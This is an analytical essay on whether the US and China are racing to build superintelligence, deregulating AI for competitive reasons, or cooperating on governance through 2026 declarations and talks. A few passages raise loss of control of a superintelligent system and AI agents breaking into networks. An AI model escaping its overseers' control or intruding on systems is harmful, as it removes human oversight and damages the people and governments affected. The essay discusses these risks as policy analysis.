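Some American commentators want a crash programme to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, before China does. The premises of this proposal are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept these premises but argue that they count against the proposal.

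If superintelligence could defeat China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would have reason to see an American project to build it as a threat to their country's existence. They might attack the project's data centres before it was complete. If they could steal the results instead, they would have less need to attack, but the United States would lose its lead. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is unlikely to work for a project of that size. China might also refrain from attacking because it expected to win the race, but the race would then be so close that neither country could spare time for safety.

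Even without a war, the United States might lose control of the system it had built. A system that could defeat any great power's armed forces could also defeat America's. Its capabilities would probably have to improve very fast to put the United States decisively ahead of every rival, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the controls did work, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over all other Americans. That would make a coup much easier, so a victory meant to protect American democracy might destroy it.

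In terms of the two-state game, Katzke and Futerman argue that A can be very large only if D1 is even larger. Two rational states would then be in a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, and each would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too.

The payoffs they print do not quite fit this description. If the row player's payoff is listed first, as is usual, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other state does. Swapping the two numbers in each outcome where only one state cooperates turns the game into a stag hunt, in which a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other will is above one in nine. That low threshold fits their view that verification need not be perfect.

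Another of their examples is less encouraging. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, with results they consider just as bad. A government that wants to survive would then build it. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of Chinese cheating below 10%, which would require fairly effective inspections.

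The argument also depends on Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states seek security rather than supremacy. A government that valued supremacy for its own sake would value A more highly and might accept considerable danger to get it.

### Could rivals check on each other?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the RAND collection, are much more doubtful about verification. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost identical and both sectors depend on it heavily. Inspectors who looked closely enough to catch cheating would also learn military and industrial secrets.

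Katzke and Futerman use earlier work by the same two scholars to reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. They agree that controls on AI in general would probably fail, but they think a superintelligence project would be easier to control because it would need enormous data centres that other countries could see, and because no economy would yet depend on the product. They add that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power.

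Finding a large data centre is easier than finding out what its computers are used for. Brundage thinks verification is feasible for the most advanced systems, but concedes that outside observation alone is unlikely to show whether computers are doing civilian or military work, or whether that work is authorised. He hopes that special hardware and software checks could help to show this without exposing secrets. Unless such methods work, a company could train a commercial model and a forbidden one in the same building.

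Sarah Kreps, also in the collection, sees transparency as a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. She also doubts that slower progress is safer. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which rivals cannot tell how far the others have got, and that rapid progress they can all observe might shorten it. Armstrong and colleagues, who find ignorance safest, are concerned with a different danger, that the winner will build something unsafe. Kreps is worried that states will misjudge each other and stumble into a conflict.

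Bargains between a leader and a laggard also require trust. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that promises of rewards, like threats, can lack credibility, because governments can abandon agreements and good intentions can change. He recommends benefits that continue only as long as the other side behaves well. A one-off payment for holding back would be a poor choice, since the rival could take the money and resume the race.

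Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI systems visibly distinct from civilian ones. They expect companies to join partly to avoid exclusion from lucrative markets. Such an agreement would be narrower than one to slow AI down, and probably easier to check.

### How much is there to win?

James Fearon argues in the same collection that artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed human abilities across a wide range of tasks, is unlikely to let one nuclear power conquer another. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at once, with no chance to rehearse. The defender could add decoys or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, even though its economy is tiny. Advanced AI might help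 a state win battles over less vital territory, but Fearon sees no decisive advantage that would justify a dangerous race.

If he is right, Katzke and Futerman's first premise is false and their argument no longer applies. Restraint may still become more attractive, because states have less to gain from racing. Fearon thinks the United States and China could share an interest in keeping AI-designed biological and chemical weapons away from individuals and small groups, though he expects this to be very hard to monitor.

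Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that there is a race to win. The race to land on the Moon had a clear end, but AI capabilities keep accumulating, and a state that is ahead one year may be behind the next. They say a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, disabling it, or threatening it with annihilation.

They also argue that a leader's progress speeds up its rivals. OpenAI overtook Google using a design that Google had published in 2017. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods mostly secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. If this is typical, a leader that slows down also slows the countries that learn from it, so it loses less of its lead than it might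 fear.

Brief leads can change the better choice in the two-state game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, A was 10, D1 was 4 and D2 was 7. If leads are brief and A is only 2, with D1 and D2 unchanged, a lone racer ends up at −2, a state left behind at −6, and two racing states at −7 each. Each state then does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last. A few countries and companies have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because success in both depends on manufacturing experience that is hard to copy. AI that improves itself could also turn a small lead into a large one. They doubt that such a lead would last, because they expect diminishing returns, shortages of hardware and electricity, and rivals catching up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. This is the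 weakest point in their case, because a rival that starts six months late may not get the chance to catch up if the leader can do something irreversible in that time.

Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race can start one, since each government treats the other's spending as proof of hostile intent. In the stag hunt above, a state holds back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back too. A few belligerent speeches could lower each state's estimate of that chance from 60% to 40%, and both would then race even though the technology had not changed. Mueller warns that a government might attack a rival's AI projects because it wrongly believed the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, so he advises the leading country not to exaggerate what its AI will be able to do.

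### What governments would have to believe

A government has an interest in joint restraint if it expects a mutual race to harm it more than it benefits it. For the leader, this means D2 must be larger than B. The leader in the earlier example refused because it expected a gain (B) of 6 and damage (D2) of 5. It would change its mind if it expected damage of 7, or if it became less sure of winning and lowered B to 4. A warning about catastrophe may therefore have little effect on a government that is certain it will come first.

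Whether governments also have reason to follow a rule depends more on A and D1. If a government that raced while others complied would put itself in more danger than its lead is worth, governments need confidence that the others will comply, and moderately good inspections may provide it. If a lead is lasting and usable, or seems to be, they also need a penalty for breaking the rule.

Governments may also disagree about whose AI is dangerous. In the earlier stag hunt, where A = 10, D1 = 12 and D2 = 20, suppose that each government trusts its own developers and expects damage of only 4 if it races alone, but still expects damage of 12 if its rival does. Each now thinks it would gain 6 by racing while its rival holds back, and each still prefers racing to being left behind. Both governments therefore believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and they would need penalties to enforce a rule that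 they could otherwise have kept by trusting each other.

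## Do governments loosen AI rules because their rivals do?

Governments that believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma can be expected to hesitate to impose safety rules on their own developers, and to be tempted to drop existing ones when a rival gets close. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that governments have behaved this way since 2022 and that it is a mistake. Abiri calls this policy the Regulation Sacrifice, in which a country gives up safety oversight to win the AI race and plans to write the rules afterwards.

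He does not dispute that there is a race, but he asks whether deregulation would make a country more secure. He says that three assumptions would all have to hold: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more to a country's security than hasty deployment takes away.

### How long does a lead last?

Much of Abiri's evidence on AI leads comes from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri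 attributes the narrowing gap partly to falling costs, openly published models and researchers changing employers.

His figures came from Stanford University's annual AI index. The next edition, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), puts the American lead on Arena at 2.7% in March 2026. These percentages are hard to interpret because Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have no meaningful zero. Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and Alibaba's 1,449. By the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer Anthropic's in about 58% of comparisons, which is little evidence that it can do anything Alibaba's cannot. The MMLU test can no longer register a lead once both countries' models answer nearly every question correctly.

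Time lags fit Abiri's question better. Most estimates compare the best open-weight models, which are usually Chinese, with the best closed ones, which are American. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, has separate estimates for general and cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

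| Source | Date | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Combined score on general tests | 3 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of task completed half the time | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Combined index of general capability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |
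| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated network attacks | 4–7 months |

The general tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

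Models only a few months apart can differ in whether they can do a task at all. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that outperformed the other open-weight model in the test, never gained full control of the target, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading American models, tested without their usual safeguards, gained full control in 20 of the 41 tasks.

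Abiri is therefore right that a given capability spreads within months, but the leaders have kept developing new ones. Open-weight models were 71 days behind closed models when Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, 130 days behind when DeepSeek released R1, and 95 days behind when Kimi K3 appeared. The same lag matters more if progress speeds up. Mozilla calculates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can. If the length doubled twice as fast, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long.

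In the two-state game, short leads encourage restraint because there is less to win. But a leader that is only four months ahead could lose its place if safety rules delayed it by four months, unless its rivals slowed down too. The length of the delay therefore matters a great deal.

### How much do rules slow developers?

Abiri argues that good rules do little to slow firms down and can even speed them up. He cites the "sandbox" of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, in which firms test new products under the regulator's supervision. Sandbox firms received authorisation 40% faster than firms on the usual route, and those that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Similarly, American regulators' median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.

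These examples compare a quick regulator with a slow one, so they don't show how much faster a company would move with no review at all, which is what supporters of deregulation want to know. Sandbox firms may also have been more promising to begin with. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth. He presents it as early evidence on AI rules, but the investors were talking about digital assets.

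Abiri regards environmental regulation as perhaps his best evidence. Under the economist Michael Porter's hypothesis, well-designed environmental rules prompt innovation that can more than repay the cost of compliance. Abiri credits California's zero-emission mandate with starting the boom in electric cars. He also cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, as confirming that environmental rules consistently drive innovation.

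In *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, a meta-analysis of more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications, Cohen and Tubb (2018) found that the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common for whole regions or countries than for individual firms or industries. The OECD also calls the evidence for the hypothesis that environmental regulation can improve competitiveness inconclusive.

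The finding still gives some support to the more modest claim that environmental rules do not usually cripple the industries they cover. This is less certain for AI. California's mandate applied to both foreign and American carmakers that sold there, while a testing requirement that bound only American AI developers would not delay Chinese ones. Cohen and Tubb also describe competitiveness rising over time, which may be too slow to help a company with a four-month lead.

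Abiri's most direct evidence about AI comes from China, where regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months in 2023 while they completed a security assessment. Abiri uses the case to show that China regulates too, but the delay was as long as many estimates of the whole American lead. He adds that most of the leading Chinese models got through in weeks once the paperwork was standard. A review that short would use up little of a four-month lead, though a six-month review could use up all of it. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

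### Does speed make a country safer?

Abiri divides the security risks into three periods. He expects the main dangers to be disinformation and hacking at first, biological weapons within a few years, and later systems that nobody can control. For each period he lists rules that would help, such as labels recording where an image came from, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and tests before release. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved American share prices. Abiri argues that a country without such rules leaves itself open to attacks of this kind.

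He makes a good case that deregulation has security costs, but he does not show that they exceed the benefits, because he does not estimate what a country loses by coming second. Some of his remedies would also not constrain the adversaries he worries about. American law can require American companies to label synthetic images, but a Russian intelligence unit running its own copy of a model can leave the labels off. For the longest time horizon he considers, he relies partly on *AI 2027*, an imagined scenario of a race that goes wrong, which illustrates the danger without showing how likely it is.

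His argument is more convincing when he combines it with the evidence that leads are brief. If rivals and criminals can get the same capability a few months later, a country benefits from its lead mainly by using those months well. AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed ones. A government that spent the time repairing its hospitals' computers would be safer and gain much more than one that only hurried out the next model.

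### Loosening in Washington and Brussels

When he took office in January 2025, President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's AI order. The White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. Executive Order 14179 then committed the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but Congress did not enact it. Supporters of the ban had warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China.

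Washington gave rivalry as its reason, but it is harder to show that rivalry was the cause, and Washington was not copying Chinese deregulation. A few days after the order, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Biden had hamstrung American companies with his rules without asking whether China would do the same. Sacks's answer was "Obviously not." In fact, as Abiri notes, China had had binding rules on generative AI since 2023.

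Domestic politics and commercial interests also played a part. Trump's party had promised to repeal Biden's order in its 2024 platform, before DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors. The new order told agencies to remove "ideological bias", which has little to do with China. AI companies wanted lighter rules for commercial reasons, and cited the rivalry when asking for them. OpenAI warned the government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) study how governments and companies behave strategically over AI rules in *AI regulation*. In a shorter account of that work, Lancieri and colleagues interpret Trump's order as a move towards the American industry's commercial interests.

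Rivalry probably mattered even so, because it made the industry's case hard to oppose. Abiri thinks many officials sincerely believe in the race and tend to see any rival's gain as their own loss. The argument has also outlasted the order. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Sacks said the United States must not slow AI down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that people who talk up Chinese models often want to argue against all AI regulation.

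The European Union has delayed its AI rules more than it has loosened them. Its AI Act imposes duties on the providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of these duties, which were due to start within days, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission wanted the delay partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. It also worried about competitiveness. In April 2025 it had said that it aimed to make Europe a global leader in AI, and it was asking how to lighten the burden on smaller companies.

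Rivalry therefore plausibly contributed to the delay in Europe, though late standards might have forced one anyway. The delay is also weak evidence that governments are competing to loosen rules on the most advanced models, since the Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models.

### Tightening in Beijing, Washington and Sacramento

Before adopting its 2023 AI rules, China removed a blanket licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that output be accurate from the draft. It kept the security assessments, the registration of algorithms and the requirement that content reflect "core socialist values". By March 2025, 346 services had registered. Abiri suggests that competition explains the softening, but admits that scholars have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts. The remaining requirements help the Communist Party control information,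 which it would want to do even without an American rival. China's example therefore shows that a government can regulate AI heavily while competing with a rival, but not that it will do so for the sake of safety.

The American change of direction in 2026 fits the race argument less well. The administration that had removed Biden's safeguards began to vet frontier models before release, and used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market for a time. The Economist, in a leader that Mint republished, concluded that the United States had started licensing AI releases and was unlikely to stop. Chinese models were catching up at the time, at least on hacking tasks, where AISI's estimate of their lag had shrunk from between six and ten months to between four and seven. If governments loosened their rules whenever a rival got closer, the United States would have loosened its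 rules then.

The more likely cause was the new models' abilities. AISI found that two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its tests began. But rivalry did affect the form of the American checks. The government at first restricted Anthropic's Fable model only for foreigners, and The Economist saw a hint of nationalism in its decisions. Fear of a rival can therefore lead a government to control who gets a model while leaving developers fairly free to build one.

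Competition also limits how far the new checks can go, because Chinese open-weight models are exempt from them. Another Economist article, *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, carried by Hindustan Times, reports that unpredictable access to American models is pushing customers towards Chinese ones. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, use of American models rose by two-thirds in June, while use of Chinese models tripled. Price was another reason to switch, since an average task cost $2.75 with Fable and $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model.

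American states have also regulated AI despite the competition. California has more AI companies to lose than any other state, yet it passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Do strict rules spread, or lax ones?

One hypothesis about competition between governments is a race to the bottom, in which they relax their rules to attract or keep business, and each relaxation puts pressure on the others. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati tested this for workers' rights in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (2013), using data on 135 countries from 1985 to 2002. When standards fell in other countries, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The effect was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves.

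The same pattern could arise if countries raised their standards together, so it does not prove that competition only lowers standards. But the result about enforcement is a useful warning for AI, because a government can keep a strict law and hardly apply it. According to Lancieri and colleagues, technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of the EU's data protection law.

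The other hypothesis is that large, strict markets pull standards up elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Manufacturers that wanted to sell in California had to build cleaner cars, and once they had paid to do so, they had less reason to oppose similar rules in other places. In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (2012), Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer found that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to places with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves.

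Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, described a related pattern called the Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide even when no other government has adopted them. The effect is strongest when a company needs the European market and making separate versions for other markets would cost more than selling a single strict one. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which switched its phones to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it.

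AI meets the second condition only in part. Blocking certain answers for users in one country is fairly cheap for a developer, so rules about content need not spread. A safety test before release is different, because the developer does it once and the result holds wherever the model is sold. Even then, the developer might prefer not to launch in a market that requires the test. Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching some of their latest AI in Europe, citing legal uncertainty.

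Lancieri and colleagues expect neither hypothesis to hold completely. In their model, a government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, the government chooses whether to pursue the evaders, and finally companies can leave. Several governments acting at once face a trade-off. If they tolerate differences, companies can exploit the laxest rules. If each insists on its own rules everywhere, companies have to build separate products and lose economies of scale.

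Lancieri and colleagues predict "strategic fragmentation" for AI. They expect each government to insist on its own rules for what it considers vital, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate where common rules bring clear economic gains, most likely within blocs of allies. They think worldwide harmonisation and a Brussels effect are both unlikely in the short to medium term. They also see a danger that rules will converge because companies persuade governments everywhere to regulate very little.

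Events since then have only partly fit the prediction. Washington's preference for American users is the sort of self-assertion the paper expected, and so is The Economist's advice that other countries make it easy for businesses to switch to models outside American control. But the paper took the January 2025 order as a signal that the United States would regulate lightly, and within eighteen months the government was vetting models before release.

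## Do governments behave as if they share this interest?

In 2026 the US government began vetting its own companies' AI models and told the United Nations that it would not accept international control of AI. Many governments now say publicly that advanced AI must stay under human control. They differ far more in which agreements they sign or refuse. A promise that requires a government to give something up is better evidence of what it wants than a speech is.

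### Two declarations

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on the margins of the UN General Assembly. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
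2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at first. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Türkiye, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Other leaders can still sign, but *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express written after the Trump–Xi summit later that week,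 still gave the total as 20 countries and the EU.

The United States and China did not sign. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not either.

Signing the Call committed signatories to little. It sets no deadline and requires nobody to spend money, and governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds. Its demands would mainly help governments know what AI systems do and set conditions on them. The demands do not include a power to stop a model or liability for anyone.

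The Paris declaration of 9 November goes further on paper. President Emmanuel Macron of France convened governments and companies at a remote meeting, and the Prime Minister of Canada published the resulting declaration as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. Of these six countries, all but France had also signed the Call, but the Call's 15 other signatory countries were not listed on the declaration when Canada published it.

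The declaration's signatories "reaffirm our shared interest and common responsibility" in building advanced AI that is safe, useful and widely available. This is a weaker claim than the two-step argument requires. Almost any government would like AI to be safe and useful, even one that expects to lose by following a common rule. The signatories come closer to the argument when they add that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

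The Paris Call's commitments touch all four of the abilities that make AI governable. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository for the non-sensitive results. They accept that everyone involved in AI is accountable according to their role. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that companies also promise mechanisms for shutting models down, though the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions.

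The commitment to strict safety standards also has a gap, because "competent national authorities" establish or recognise those standards. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important national authority is the US government, which did not sign. If it sets a low standard, the two companies can keep their promise by meeting it.

### Washington wants control at home

Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, according to The Irish Times. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

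Trump gave a more revealing reason after meeting Xi Jinping that week. He did not want to "integrate" because, in his view, the United States was far ahead and a country in the lead should not open up its AI to a rival. In the two-state game, Trump seems to expect a large gain from winning and little damage from the race. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", at the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

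But a government might refuse to open its laboratories to a rival and still want both countries to follow the same safety rule. In that remark, Trump rejected closer cooperation in general. He did not address a rule that inspectors could check without learning how American models work.

The Trump administration does want some control over AI at home. Days after the summit, it announced a voluntary accord under which companies promised to monitor their models and hire outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December officials met Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX to set a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have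 a board committee review their compliance by that date.

These promises resemble the Call's first demand, which is for protocols and independent evaluators. The administration therefore objects less to the safeguards than to letting anyone abroad have a say in them. The accord could make American AI somewhat more governable for the US government while doing nothing for the governments of Australia or Kenya.

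Other American measures would make foreign governments more dependent. On 20 November Trump announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Australia's leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic comes partly from the data centres they hope to build there, so Australia would lose some of that leverage if the penalties worked.

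### Beijing wants the United Nations in charge

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same Security Council meeting that countries should align their AI governance and technical standards and form a global framework "at an early date". A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, later said the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In 2025, China also proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization. According to the Indian Express, many developing countries find it attractive because Beijing presents AI as part of their right to development.

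This sounds much closer to the Call than anything from Washington, yet China did not sign it. One possible reason is that the Call asks for mandatory testing by independent evaluators with real access to the models. Chinese officials already assess models at home, but they might not want foreigners to do it. They may also prefer an institution they helped design.

China has given up very little so far. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) describes Beijing as happy to hold the rhetorical high ground "while conceding nothing on capability". Chinese companies continue to release open-weight models, which no government can recall. Those models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and China was using them to court other countries during the September summit, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.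 Unlimited releases are hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping AI under human control as the models become more capable.

In his speech, Fu attacked Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to make AI and semiconductor supply chains less dependent on China. He accused its organisers of forming "exclusive small circles" and forcing countries to pick sides in order to monopolise technology. He said every country should be free to choose AI products according to its needs and market forces. The criticism has some force, because a supply chain that excludes one of the two leading AI powers is a poor basis for rules that need both. But China also stands to benefit from the freedom Fu defended, because it would let countries buy Chinese products.

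### A telephone line and some guardrails

The US and Chinese governments have talked to each other more than their speeches suggest. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the two sides particularly wanted to keep AI models away from "non-state actors", which include criminals and terrorists.

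Just before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the question of U.S.-China AI guardrails "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (Political Wire, 2026). He and Xi nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

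The Tribune argues that the channel falls short of the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Both sides then knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but nobody has defined an AI incident or said what each side would have to report.

The missing definition matters because a government will not always want to give a warning. Suppose an American agent breaks into a Chinese network by accident, and telling Beijing would do Washington 5 units of harm through embarrassment and exposed weaknesses. If Chinese officials find the intrusion themselves and take it for an attack, their response will do the United States 100 units of harm. If the chance of that is 10%, silence does 10 units of harm on average, so Washington should call. If it is 1%, the average harm is only 1 unit, so Washington has reason to keep quiet. Australia took twelve weeks to learn of the Medicare breach, and learned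 of it only because OpenAI wrote, so the lower probability may often be the realistic one. A clear duty to report would help most when a government has reason to keep quiet, but the two governments have announced none.

The channel needs no enforcement and very little trust to work in cases where silence is dangerous. That makes it useful, but it also makes it poor evidence about whether either government would accept rules that slowed its companies down. The channel doesn't help third countries either. If an American AI agent broke into an Australian website again, the Australian government would not hear about it through the line to Beijing.

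On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. It is not clear whether officials also held the separate dialogue session they had promised for that month.

The Shenzhen meeting produced two announcements. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Trump said he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", because the technology "may be too super". He did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

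The military understanding is also vague. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a much smaller category. An officer who approved every AI recommendation within two seconds would arguably be "involved". No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that by 28 November neither side had explained how it would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations.

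The United States and China have agreed only on topics for their AI talks, but their trade talks are more specific. They set up a Board of Trade after the May summit, and it held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Its members are still negotiating tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods, but they are at least bargaining over named products and a sum of money.

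They also kept competing while they talked. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

### India and the countries that buy

India's absence from the Call is important because India is a large market that neither AI power controls. The available explanations come from Indian commentators, not the government. According to The Tribune, India has consistently argued that governance must not make the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it permanent. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February and has joined Pax Silica, but distrust of China has kept it out of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

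The Call tries to meet this worry by saying that governments should strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. But it promises access to scientific expertise and evaluation, whereas The Indian Express advises India to accept oversight only in return for fair access to computing power and models. The signatories could hardly have offered such access, since most of the computing power belongs to two countries that did not sign.

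Britain and Japan are also absent from the list, but both seem willing to share methods. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the Paris meeting and plans to make AI prominent when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on testing, but Japan at least wants to keep its own rules, and she said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

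Singapore did sign, and its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained that AI's risks cross borders and that safeguards therefore require international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. His reasoning is nearly the same as the first step of the two-step argument. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further and suggested a UN framework convention like the one on climate change.

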